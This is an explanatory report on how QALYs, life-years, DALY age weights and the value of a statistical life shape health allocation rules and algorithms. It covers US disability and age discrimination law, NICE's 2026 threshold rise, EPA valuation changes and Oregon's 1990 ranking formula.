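The Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* forbids the health secretary to use a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare. The ban also covers any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". The same limit applies when the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which Congress set up to fund comparisons of treatments, recommends care or judges what is cost-effective.

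Another part of the law bars Medicare from using findings from research conducted under the institute's programme in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. Medicare may still use the findings to compare how well treatments extend life in patients of a given age or with a given disability. If one drug adds three years for people with kidney disease and another adds two, Medicare can take the difference into account.

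These limits are narrower than a ban on QALYs. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and the threshold rule does not cover Medicaid or private insurers' own policies. It also does not apply to a hospital that ranks patients for an intensive care bed by QALYs, because the hospital is not setting Medicare coverage or payment. The wording also seems to allow a threshold based on cost per evLYG, since that measure does not discount added years for disability. PIPC argues that Congress did not intend the ban to encourage a search for loopholes.

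### What 45 CFR 84.57 reaches in an algorithm

In May 2024, HHS issued a broader rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. Its provision on measures of value, *Value assessment methods* (45 CFR 84.57, 2024), applies to recipients of HHS funding, such as state agencies and most hospitals. They may not use any method that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people an equal chance of receiving a service.

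The sentence covers "any" tool, so a software designer cannot avoid it by renaming the QALY. Because it covers referrals and the withdrawal of care as well as eligibility, it applies to software that selects candidates for a programme or recommends when to stop treatment. It also applies when a recipient acts through a contract or licence, so a hospital remains responsible for a score it bought from a company.

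Whether a system breaks the rule depends on what it counts. The table gives a plain reading of the wording.

| What the software uses to rank patients | Does it discount life extension on the basis of disability? |
|---|---|
| QALYs gained, with added years at the patient's own quality weight | Yes, when a disability lowers the weight |
| evLYG | No, because every added year has the same weight |
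| Life-years gained, without quality weights | Not explicitly, but unclear when a disability shortens the forecast |
| QALYs gained only from better health | No, because the treatment does not extend life |
| Predicted cost or length of stay | No, because the software puts no value on life extension |

The 2008 kidney score would be a hard case. It counted each year back on dialysis after a failed transplant as 0.8 of a year, which looks like a discount for disability. But everyone on the waiting list had kidney failure, and the same weight increased the credit for getting off dialysis.

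Software that passes this test can still violate 45 CFR 84.56, which bans disability discrimination in medical treatment. According to Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act*, the ban covers the allocation of scarce resources. HHS explained in the Federal Register's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) that a hospital may refuse a treatment that would not work for a particular patient, but may not refuse life-sustaining treatment because its staff or ethics committee believe that life with the patient's disabilities is not worth living.

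An intermediate case is a treatment that works, but less well, in people with a certain disability. HHS says evidence of reduced effectiveness is relevant, and that whether denying the treatment is discriminatory may depend on how strong the evidence is, whether the treatment is ineffective or only less effective, and what standard the provider applies to other patients. A hospital that funds a drug with a 20% success rate for most patients would have trouble defending a refusal to fund it for disabled patients with the same chance of success.

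HHS also expects an individual assessment in most cases and warns against judgements based on a diagnosis alone. A rule that took two points off everyone with heart failure would clearly risk failing this standard. A statistical model is harder to classify because it may combine twenty facts about a patient, as an individual assessment might, but usually multiplies the risk by the same factor for everyone with a given diagnosis. HHS's explanation does not specify how much individual detail a forecast needs, and the department says it will decide each complaint on its facts.

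### Did the Texas lawsuit remove the rule?

45 CFR 84.57 remained in force after *Texas v. Kennedy* ended in September 2026. Texas and other states had brought the case against the 2024 rule that contains 84.57, mainly because other provisions required states to serve disabled people in the community instead of institutions where appropriate. Those provisions do not concern QALYs, but the states argued in their *Plaintiff States' Opposed Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026) that no part of the rule could survive without them. They asked the judge to strike down the whole rule, which could have removed 84.57 too.

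The case ended in a narrower settlement. The Justice Department issued a legal opinion in June that federal disability law does not require states to provide care in the community, and the federal government then stopped defending that part of the rule. The State of Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists each provision the two sides wanted the judge to cancel. All concern care in the "most integrated setting", and neither 84.56 nor 84.57 is on the list.

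The judge approved the settlement on 23 September. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), a joint statement by groups that strongly oppose the settlement, confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in place. HHS had amended the rule in May, but that amendment, *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns deadlines for making websites and apps accessible.

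Section 84.57 is less secure than the Affordable Care Act's limits for Medicare, which only Congress can repeal. HHS could repeal 84.57 through a new rulemaking, and the states can bring their remaining claims again because the judge dismissed them without prejudice.

### Has Congress extended the ban?

A bill to extend the ban on QALY thresholds has made little progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) would apply the ban to all federal health programmes from January 2027, including Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, Medicare's private plans and the insurance of federal employees. States would have to comply, and officials could not waive the ban for pilot schemes.

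The bill would also extend the ban to any measure that gives less value to extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person. A measure like the evLYG would still seem to pass the disability part of this test. The bill's sponsors treat the harm from QALYs as established, since they ask for an annual report on how QALYs negatively affect people with intellectual and developmental disabilities.

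Representative Kat Cammack introduced the bill on 10 June 2025, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. A year later, Congress Docket's legislation-tracking page, *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further action.

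## Is counting life-years unfair to older people, or to younger ones?

Counting life-years usually puts younger patients first, because they have more years to gain. Some critics call this unfair to older people. Others think it does too little for the young, because a young person with a short prognosis also scores badly. A score that counts only the next few years can instead favour older patients, as the UK liver score does.

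### Two patients and three ideas of fairness

Suppose two patients will die soon without the only available treatment. With treatment, a 25-year-old who has another serious illness would live three more years, and a 65-year-old would live fifteen.

| View | What it compares | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | Both want to go on living | Neither |
| More years are a greater benefit | 3 years gained against 15 | The 65-year-old |
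| Fair innings: the fewer years someone has had, the stronger their claim | 25 years lived against 65 | The 25-year-old |
| Fair innings with a threshold of 70 | Both are under 70 | Neither |

The philosopher John Taurek proposed tossing a coin to decide whether a drug should save five people or one, giving everyone an equal chance. He saw no greater loss on either side because each person would lose only their own life. Andrade (2024), in *Ethical Shortcomings of QALY*, rejects the coin toss but calls QALYs "fundamentally ageist", because young people have more years to gain and are more likely to recover fully. Andrade considers any policy that disproportionately harms one group unjust, whatever its intent. By that standard, a rule that simply saved the most lives would also be unjust, since older patients often have a lower chance of surviving intensive care.

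One argument for counting life-years uses the veil of ignorance. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a choice between saving a 20-year-old who would live about 60 more years and a 60-year-old who would live about 20. Someone with an equal chance of being either could expect 30 years if the younger patient always came first, 20 from a coin toss and 10 if the older patient always came first.

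This argument is stronger for age than for disability, because everyone who is 60 was once 20. The philosopher Norman Daniels argues that limiting care by age can be prudent for people planning over a whole life. But Brauer explains in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels’ Just health* (2008) that fairness between age groups also depends on fairness between generations. Someone who was already 65 when the US kidney rule changed in 2014 could lose priority to younger candidates without having had that priority when young.

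The fair innings argument is based on how much life people have already had. The health economist Alan Williams described it as the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as seventy years. On this view, anyone who dies earlier has been cheated, and anyone who lives longer is "living on borrowed time". In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) concluded that this idea requires more discrimination against older people than efficiency alone would. He accepted what this meant for him and, according to *One and done?*, called for "self-restraint by us elderly".

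John Harris, who objected to QALYs partly because they favour the young, also accepted a form of the fair innings argument. He set the threshold at 70 and gave everyone below it equal priority. In the example, he would give the two patients equal priority, while Williams's version would favour the 25-year-old.

To use Williams's version in an allocation score, a designer has to decide how much more a year is worth to someone who has had fewer, because the principle does not specify this. The 25-year-old comes first only if each of their years counts more than five times as much as the 65-year-old's (15 ÷ 3).

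### Is age a good measure of how much life someone has had?

Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that lives vary too much for age to show who has had less. At 34, Davies had had a better life than some people aged 70 or older whose lives had been made much worse by poverty, racism or illness. Any age threshold has the same problem. If 70 is the age at which the average person has had enough from life, many people reach it without having had enough. If it is the age at which even the worst-off have had enough, most people reached that point years earlier.

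Williams partly anticipated this by including quality of life. A 70-year-old whose health has averaged a weight of 0.6 has had 42 QALYs, while a 50-year-old at 0.95 has had 47.5. Under this version the older patient has the stronger claim. Counting past QALYs could also help people with lifelong disabilities, who often lose out when a hospital counts only future ones. But few hospitals could reconstruct a patient's health since birth, so most would probably use age instead.

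Davies also distinguishes giving low priority to the old from giving high priority to the young. A rule could do one without the other, because it also covers people in middle age. Davies rejects low priority for the old but sees a possible case for putting children first, since anyone who dies in childhood is among the worst-off.

### What the public thinks

Surveys show broad support for saving a child before an old person, and much less agreement about ages in between. In an older study that Davies cites, 94% of respondents chose a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old, and 80% chose a 35-year-old over a 60-year-old. More than half gave no answer when the patients were 2 and 8.

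Remaining life expectancy does not fully explain these preferences. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium* reports that people strongly preferred to save younger lives even when both patients had the same number of years left. In an older Swedish study cited in *Age in the Time of COVID-19*, people would on average sacrifice thirty-five 70-year-olds to save one 30-year-old. If the 30-year-old had 50 years left and each 70-year-old had 15, counting life-years would favour the 30-year-old over three of them but not over four.

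More recent studies have found more varied views. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (2024), most participants would give the last intensive care place to the younger of two otherwise tied patients. Some wanted young people to have the chance to live through later stages of life, while others thought they would recover better, which is an argument about medical benefit. But participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), a study based on group deliberation, firmly rejected fair innings as arbitrary and unfair. People may accept age as a tie-breaker but not as a general principle.

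*Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent* (2025) found that approval of policies favouring the young fell as respondents' age rose. Respondents' choices between patients also often conflicted with the policies they said they preferred.

Official triage guidelines also disagreed. According to *Systemising triage*, intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand put younger patients first when clinical priority was similar, and Canada's and Pakistan's guidelines suggested something similar. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the idea, and the Spanish ministry said it violated equal human dignity.

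### Why the original DALY valued early adulthood most

The first DALYs contained a different judgement about age. They counted a healthy year in early adulthood for more than one in childhood or old age. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, explained that the weights reflected how much the young and the elderly depend on other adults. In the standard version, the weight of a year was proportional to:

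age × e^(−0.04 × age)

This weighting peaked at age 25 (1 ÷ 0.04). A year of life at 5 or at 70 counted for slightly less than half as much as a year at 25.

The weights applied to each year lost, so a newborn's death still counted as losing the highly valued years of early adulthood. The table's figures are undiscounted and based on each person otherwise living to 80.

| Age at death | Years lost | Weighted years lost (a year at 25 counts as 1) |
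|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 56 |
| 25 | 55 | 38 |
| 70 | 10 | 4 |

Without age weights, a death at 25 counts 5.5 times as much as a death at 70. The weights raised this to more than nine times but barely changed the comparison between a newborn and a 25-year-old. They disadvantaged children mainly when a disease made them ill without killing them, because a year of illness at 5 counted less than half as much as one at 25.

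*The Burden of Tick-Borne Encephalitis in Disability-Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Slovenia* gives productivity as the main reason for age weights. This is a judgement about what people do for others, whereas the fair innings argument is about how much life they have had. *Burden of disease in Thailand* leaves the weights out on the grounds that children and older people should not count for less than other adults.

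According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the Global Burden of Disease study dropped the weights in 2010 to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, so its researchers did not necessarily accept the ethical objection. DALYs still count more years lost when someone dies young.

### The "senior discount"

The VSL avoids this difference if an agency uses the same value for everyone. But in two economic analyses in 2002, the EPA valued saving a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than the standard amount. In *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, Eidelson (2013) recounts how protesters came to an EPA meeting wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off". The EPA abandoned the lower value in May 2003.

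The discount could have decided whether a rule went ahead. Suppose a clean-air rule would save 100 people over 70 at a cost of $800 million. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $1 billion and the rule passes. With the 37% discount, the benefit is $630 million and the rule fails, so younger people who breathe the same air lose the protection too.

Valuing life-years instead could produce an even larger discount. At the US health department's figure of about $611,000 per discounted year, saving someone with 12 years left would be worth roughly $6.1 million, 57% less than the department's standard VSL of $14.1 million. A single value per year may also not match what people would pay. *Obstructed Labor and Caesarean Delivery* cites evidence that the value people place on a life-year peaks at about two-thirds of life expectancy. For someone who expects to live to 80, the peak is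 at about age 53, much later than in the DALY weights.

### Why the law stopped one kidney rule and allowed another

The US Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in federally funded programmes, including transplant centres. But it lets programmes use reasonable factors other than age, even if those factors put older people at a disadvantage. It also allows age limits set by statute, and lets programmes use age where they need to for their normal operation or to meet an objective stated in law.

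A programme can justify using age by its normal operation or legal objectives only if age is a proxy for something it needs to assess but cannot practically measure in each person. The same condition applies to hospitals writing triage plans.

This test mattered when OPTN redesigned kidney allocation. A 2011 draft would have given preference for most kidneys to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials called the limit arbitrary, because a candidate whose age differs from the donor's by 16 years is not very different medically from one whose age differs by 14, and OPTN scrapped the draft.

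The rule that replaced it still uses age as one of four factors used to predict survival after a transplant. Officials accepted this because age can stand in for conditions such as heart disease, which OPTN's data did not record.

Eidelson doubts that the two rules differ so clearly. Under the survival score, a candidate can still miss out on a better kidney by being a year too old, although that year makes little medical difference. The score may predict survival better than age alone, but most of the improvement comes from the other facts, such as diabetes and time on dialysis, so that improvement does not justify including age.

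Besides predicting survival accurately, OPTN has to show that it needs to predict survival at all. The government gave the example of a medical school that rejects applicants aged 35 or over because younger graduates will practise for longer. Officials said the school would fail the test because its purpose is to train competent doctors, and general appeals to efficiency do not justify excluding people by age. Eidelson thinks OPTN has a better case because federal rules require it to make the best use of donated organs and avoid wasting them. This conclusion is tentative because courts had rarely interpreted the Act.

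### Can an accurate rule still be disrespectful?

Eidelson also objects that a rule favouring people with more years left can express the view that older people matter less, even if the rule is entirely rational and older people do, on average, have fewer years left. In principle, a longer future can be more worth saving without the person being worth more, but Eidelson calls this distinction "very thin". People who already hear that the old are useless or a burden may take low priority as official agreement.

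The EPA protest is a good example, since few protesters would have denied that a 75-year-old has less time left than a 30-year-old. A federal task force raised a similar concern about transplants in 1986. It urged "utmost caution" in using age and recommended widely accepted medical criteria, so that allocation would not seem to judge people's social worth. This may explain why officials tolerated age as part of a medical formula but not as an explicit matching rule.

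But if the problem is the message a rule sends, designers could reduce it by making age harder to see, without changing who gets a kidney. Older candidates might feel less insulted and still wait just as long. The argument is a better reason to explain and debate an age rule publicly than a way to choose between patients. It also has to be weighed against the message that a purely first-come, first-served system might send to a 25-year-old who dies waiting.

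### The time horizon is a choice about age

Two algorithms that both maximise life-years gained can rank older and younger patients in opposite orders, depending on how many years ahead they count. Long horizons tend to favour younger patients, while short ones can favour older patients, as the UK's five-year liver score does.

For a younger patient who would live longer than an older one, with or without treatment, the order changes at:

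Horizon = older patient's full gain + younger patient's survival without treatment

For the 65-year-old and 35-year-old liver patients compared earlier, this gives 11.3 + 2.4 = 13.7 years.

If both patients would die at once without treatment, as in many ventilator cases, a short horizon leaves out the younger patient's extra years but cannot put the older patient ahead unless that patient is more likely to survive with treatment. The reversal is therefore a particular risk in organ allocation, because many candidates can live for years without a transplant.

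A longer horizon would not help every younger patient. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, from 2026, compares average survival with and without a transplant:

| Age at transplant | Years with a transplant | Years without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
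| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

The youngest group gained less than people aged 50 to 69 because they lived longer without a transplant. These averages also include survival only up to a fixed point, which leaves out some of the years young recipients can expect to live. Patients who received a liver may have differed from those who did not, so the transplant may not explain all of the difference in survival.

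Age rules like the abandoned kidney draft attract legal scrutiny, but a time horizon may not, because it does not mention age. Under the US Act, it would probably count as a reasonable factor other than age. People can still notice its effect. AI Snake Oil reports that in 2015, three years before the UK liver score came into use, a patient group warned that a five-year cap would underestimate the benefit to younger patients.

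AI Snake Oil suggests that designers could collect longer-term data, or set limits on the age distribution of recipients and maximise benefit within those limits. Setting limits would require the health service to say openly how it thinks livers should be shared between age groups.

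## What does pricing health by willingness to pay bring into an allocation rule?

Pricing health by willingness to pay makes its value depend on income. People with more money can pay more to reduce the same risk, so a value of a statistical life estimated from each group's own choices is higher for richer people. Governments usually avoid this within a country by using one figure for everyone, but income can still affect the result when a rule compares countries or weighs deaths against lost earnings.

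A cost-effectiveness threshold can mean either what people would pay for a QALY or what it costs the health service to produce one elsewhere, and the two figures can be very different.

### Why richer people's safety gets a higher price

Suppose people in a rich district would each pay $1,500 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, and people in a poor district would pay $500. Dividing each payment by the risk reduction gives a VSL of $15 million in the rich district and $5 million in the poor one. People in the poor district may value their lives just as much, but they have less money left after rent and food.

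Suppose software has to choose a site for one air-cleaning project, which would save five lives in the rich district or ten in the poor one. If it values lives at each district's own VSL, the benefit is $75 million in the rich district and $50 million in the poor one, so the software would save five people instead of ten.

Analysts apply similar differences between countries. Many poorer countries have few studies of their own, so analysts take a VSL from a richer country and adjust it for income:

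VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Take a country A with an average income of $80,000 and a VSL of $14 million, and a country B with an average income of $8,000:

| Income elasticity (e) | VSL in country B | Deaths in B that count as much as one death in A |
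|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.2 million | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | $1.4 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | $0.44 million | 32 |

The adjustment makes sense when country B is spending its own money. At $14 million per statistical life, a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,400 per person, more than a sixth of B's average income. A government that required people to pay that much for safety would take money they would rather spend on food or school. At $1.4 million, the same reduction is worth $140.

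The same figures are much harder to defend if an international fund uses them to divide vaccines between A and B. The fund's money doesn't come from people in B, so their low incomes are no reason to protect them less. With an elasticity of 1, the fund would prevent one death in A rather than nine in B.

### Does one figure for everyone solve the problem?

Using a single VSL throughout a country removes the most obvious unfairness, which is that the lives of richer people count for more. For example, a poor district and a rich district might have equal populations. If the average person across both would pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the common VSL is $10 million. A project that would save ten people in the poor district or five in the rich one is then worth $100 million in the poor district and $50 million in the rich one, so the software chooses the poor district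 and saves ten people.

Whether a common VSL helps poorer people also depends on who pays. Suppose a water-safety rule cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 and adds $800 to each person's bills. At the common VSL, the benefit is $1,000 per person and the rule passes. But people in the poor district would have paid only $500, so by their own valuation they lose $300 each. If the water company's owners bear the cost instead, each person in the poor district gets a benefit they value at $500 and pays nothing. Some economists therefore defend separate VSLs when the people protected also pay, although a government could instead keep one VSL and subsidise poorer households' bills.

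A single national figure also provides no way to compare people in different countries. Income still affects the rest of the calculation, where lost wages and output count in dollars.

### Which allocation models use the VSL?

The VSL is also used in models of policy for whole populations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists used it to compare the deaths that lockdowns might prevent with the economic output that would be lost. Some models of vaccine priority also included a money value for deaths, to allow comparison with economic losses.

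If a model counts only deaths, using the same VSL for everyone cannot change the order of priority, because it multiplies every death by the same number. The VSL can change the order once the model also counts other sums of money. Suppose a dose of vaccine would cut an older person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Given to a worker, it would cut the risk by only 1 in 10,000 but also prevent $9,000 of lost output. The table uses the US health department's low, central and high VSLs.

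| VSL | Value of a dose for the older person | Value of a dose for the worker | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million | $6,600 | $660 + $9,000 = $9,660 | Worker |
| $14.1 million | $14,100 | $1,410 + $9,000 = $10,410 | Older person |
| $21.5 million | $21,500 | $2,150 + $9,000 = $11,150 | Older person |

The order changes at a VSL of $10 million, well inside the department's range. Income also affects the order, even though everyone has the same VSL. If the worker's job produced half as much, the dose would prevent $4,500 of lost output and the older person would come first at all three values. At the low value, a well-paid worker would therefore get the vaccine before an older person, who would in turn get it before a badly paid worker at the same risk as the well-paid one.

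None of the organ, triage, care-management or coverage systems described above uses the VSL to rank patients, and there seems to be no documented patient-level system that does. The VSL holds only for small risks. Using the same figure for every patient could not put one ahead of another, and using figures based on each patient's own willingness to pay would put richer patients first.

### Two meanings of a threshold per QALY

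Health services rarely use the VSL, but many put a price on health through a cost-effectiveness threshold. One way to set the threshold is to ask what people would pay for a QALY. The US health department's value of $726,000 per QALY, derived from the VSL, is one such figure. The other way is to estimate the opportunity cost, which is how much health the same money would produce elsewhere in the health service.

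Suppose a new drug would cost the NHS an extra £3 million a year and gain 100 QALYs, or £30,000 per QALY. If people would pay £50,000 for a QALY, the health gain is worth £5 million and the drug looks like good value. But if other NHS services produce a QALY for £13,000, the same £3 million would gain about 231 QALYs there. Funding the drug from a fixed budget then causes a net loss of about 131 QALYs.

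It could both be true that people value a QALY at £50,000 and that the NHS can produce one for £13,000. If so, there is a good case for giving the NHS more money. Raising the threshold, however, only changes which services get the existing budget.

*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, an editorial by Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), argues that NICE should base its threshold on opportunity cost, which is also the basis given in NICE's manual. But those who set the original range of £20,000 to £30,000 relied on their judgement, because nobody had yet estimated the opportunity cost.

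The editorial puts the cost of an extra QALY in the NHS at about £13,000, citing a 2015 study led by the economist Karl Claxton. Such studies compare changes in NHS spending with changes in deaths from different diseases. They adjust for differences in need because sicker areas often receive more money, which would otherwise make spending look harmful. They then estimate the effect on quality of life.

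Other evidence points the same way:

- Later studies also put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000.
- A 2025 estimate by Claxton and Mark Sculpher, also cited in the editorial, is that taking £1 billion a year from other care would lose nearly 120,000 QALYs. This implies a cost of a little over £8,300 per QALY.
- A study of drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 found a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs, because the money would have produced more health elsewhere.

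Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say that the estimates have "converged remarkably". However, Claxton co-wrote all four studies they cite for the cost of a QALY, so the results are less independent than that phrase suggests. The estimates also describe the average effect of changes in spending, and usually nobody can identify the operation or clinic that a new drug displaced. Even so, the true cost would have to be more than 50% above £13,000 to reach the bottom of NICE's old range.

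### How NICE's range rose in 2026

The UK government announced the new range of £25,000 to £35,000 in December 2025 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. The US agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for at least three years. In return, the UK promised to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of national income to at least 0.6% by 2036, and to reduce the rebates that drug companies pay the NHS. Most accounts date the start of the new range to April 2026, although a conference study, *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?*, gives 24 March.

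UK ministers had no power to set NICE's threshold, so they changed the law. According to the government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), they can now tell NICE which threshold to use when it appraises medicines, including treatments for very rare diseases. NICE no longer has to consult the public on changes to its methods that follow from such an order, although 76% of the 203 people and organisations that answered the government's consultation opposed dropping this requirement. NICE still controls its other methods, and its committees still judge each treatment.

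The government argues that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a political choice. NICE agrees that the government should decide how much a tax-funded health service spends. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE, a health economics research organisation, also sees a good case for elected ministers setting the figure, since they can consider goals such as investment as well as health. But OHE asks what evidence supports this range and how ministers will calculate the next one.

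The government's case is weakest on disclosure. Ministers can reasonably choose to support the drug industry even if this causes some loss of health, but the public cannot judge that choice without an estimate of the loss. According to the Nuffield Trust's *We need transparency about diverted NHS funds under US trade agreement*, the government refused to release its detailed impact assessment, saying that publication would harm trade relations.

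The new range may not add many treatments. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects to approve three to five more under the new range. Those could still be about half the medicines it would otherwise have rejected, and they might greatly benefit the patients who receive them. In November 2026, the British drug industry's association estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure accounts for patients who lose other care.

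For medicines that NICE would have approved anyway, a higher threshold may mainly raise the price. Suppose a drug gains each patient 0.5 QALYs. At £30,000 per QALY, the manufacturer can charge up to £15,000 more than the cost of current care, and at £35,000 it can charge up to £17,500 more. If 10,000 patients take the drug, the NHS could pay an extra £25 million for the same health gain. Spent elsewhere at £13,000 per QALY, that money would have gained about 1,900 QALYs.

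Smaller rebates also raise the NHS's costs. Cross, Claxton and Hill report in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* that the rebate rate falls from 23% to 14.5%, so the net cost to the NHS of £100 of these medicines rises from £77 to £85.50.

A hospital that copied the new figure into an alert would be using a price from a trade deal to decide whom to treat. In the earlier falls-prevention example, the cut-off risk was 24% at £25,000 per QALY, but it would be 46% at £13,000.

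### How much other care would the deal displace?

Cross and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. If the government provides no additional funding, they expect about 229,000 deaths that the displaced care would have prevented. Including the indirect effect on social care raises the figure to 291,000. As examples of better uses of the money, they list help to stop smoking, which costs at most £6,875 per QALY, and programmes to increase exercise, which cost between £495 and £2,754.

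These estimates cover the whole deal and come mainly from the promise to double the share of national income spent on new medicines, so they don't show the effect of the higher threshold alone. The researchers also did not reduce the figure of 229,000 deaths to account for deaths that additional medicines might prevent. They think most of the money will go on higher prices, in which case the reduction would be small.

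The result also depends on where the money comes from. According to KRDO, a local US news outlet, the UK health department does not recognise the figure of about £45 billion and says it has already set money aside for the deal. Cross and colleagues reply that the government fixed the NHS budget six months before it agreed the deal, so the money must come from other care. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for a £3.3 billion rise in spending on branded medicines between 2025/26 and 2028/29. But money set aside within the health budget has an opportunity cost, because the NHS could have spent it on something else.

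The exact number of deaths is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect. If the NHS pays more for the same medicines from the same budget, it has less to spend on everything else. The health department itself uses such estimates in its impact assessments.

### Leaving out a value is also a choice

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, the agency said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision" (EPA, 2026). It will continue to estimate emissions, and says it will resume the valuations once it is confident in the modelling.

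The EPA reasonably objects to one of its own methods, which multiplies the tons of pollution avoided by a national average benefit per ton. A ton released near a city can do more harm than one released far from people, and the average doesn't account for this. But such uncertainty is a reason to give a range or use a more detailed model, and the EPA had often done both.

The agency also did not apply the same standard to costs. In its analysis, it describes the costs for each affected turbine as "likely over-estimated" but still gives them in dollars. It assigns no dollar value to any effect on health, and concludes that the rule will save $33.8 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) object to this unequal treatment in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Janet McCabe, a former deputy head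 of the agency, told the journalist Umair Irfan that "there's never a perfect estimate of costs or benefits".

When an analyst adds up costs and benefits in dollars, a benefit with no dollar value counts as zero. Robinson gives the example of the EPA's 2024 limit on fine particles, which the agency expected to cost about $590 million in 2032 and produce more than $22 billion in benefits. The benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of about 37 for the costs to exceed them. Without a value for health, the comparison would show only the $590 million cost.

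An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not putting a money value on health effects does not mean ignoring them. The law partly supports this. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told the EPA to set most air-pollution standards without weighing their costs against the money value of health. In 2001, the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency may not consider costs when it sets the main national limits on air pollution. Leaving out the money values therefore does not automatically weaken a standard, but it can affect which rules the government pursues and how it defends them.

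Outside researchers still estimate the health effects. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, projects 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050 from completed and proposed cuts to vehicle and power-plant standards. For the power-plant repeal, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice the EPA's estimate of the savings. Bryan Hubbell, who co-wrote both this study and the criticism of the EPA's change, used to lead the agency's work on such estimates, so he is partly defending his own methods.

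An analyst who doubts the benefit estimate can still calculate how large the benefit must be to cover the costs. At $10 million per statistical life, the 2024 limit would cover its costs in 2032 if it prevented 59 deaths. The EPA expected it to prevent at least 2,000.

The designer of an allocation score can report how low an uncertain quality weight would have to be to change who ranks first.

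## What changes when software applies the measure instead of a committee?

A committee can reject a result that looks wrong, while software applies the formula's result to every patient. The committee's freedom helps when the formula has left out something important, but does harm when members are biased or treat similar cases differently. The best-documented comparison comes from Oregon, where a state commission used a formula to rank treatments rather than individual patients, disliked the result and reordered the list by hand.

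### Oregon's computed list

In 1989, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line and to control the cost by covering fewer treatments. The legislature created a Health Services Commission of 11 people, five of them doctors, to rank treatments by importance. In May 1990, the commission tried a formula. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reproduces a 1992 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment that sets it out:

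Score = cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Each treatment's score was its cost divided by the product of its net benefit and its duration, which gives a cost per QALY. Treatments with lower scores ranked higher. The net benefit was the average improvement in the quality weight. To calculate it, clinicians estimated how likely patients were to be dead, ill or in perfect health after five years, with and without the treatment. The weights came from a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated states of health from 0, "as bad as death", to 100. For operations on chronic ear infections, the cost was $1,500, the net benefit 0.241 and the duration 69 years, which gives about $90 per QALY.

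DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the rankings conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. They give the example of treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, which ranked above treatments for very serious conditions because it was cheap and worked well.

The physician David Hadorn publicised other examples in 1991. Tooth capping ranked next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, and splints for a painful jaw joint ranked next to removal of an inflamed appendix.

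| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |
| Jaw splints | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.8 | $123 |
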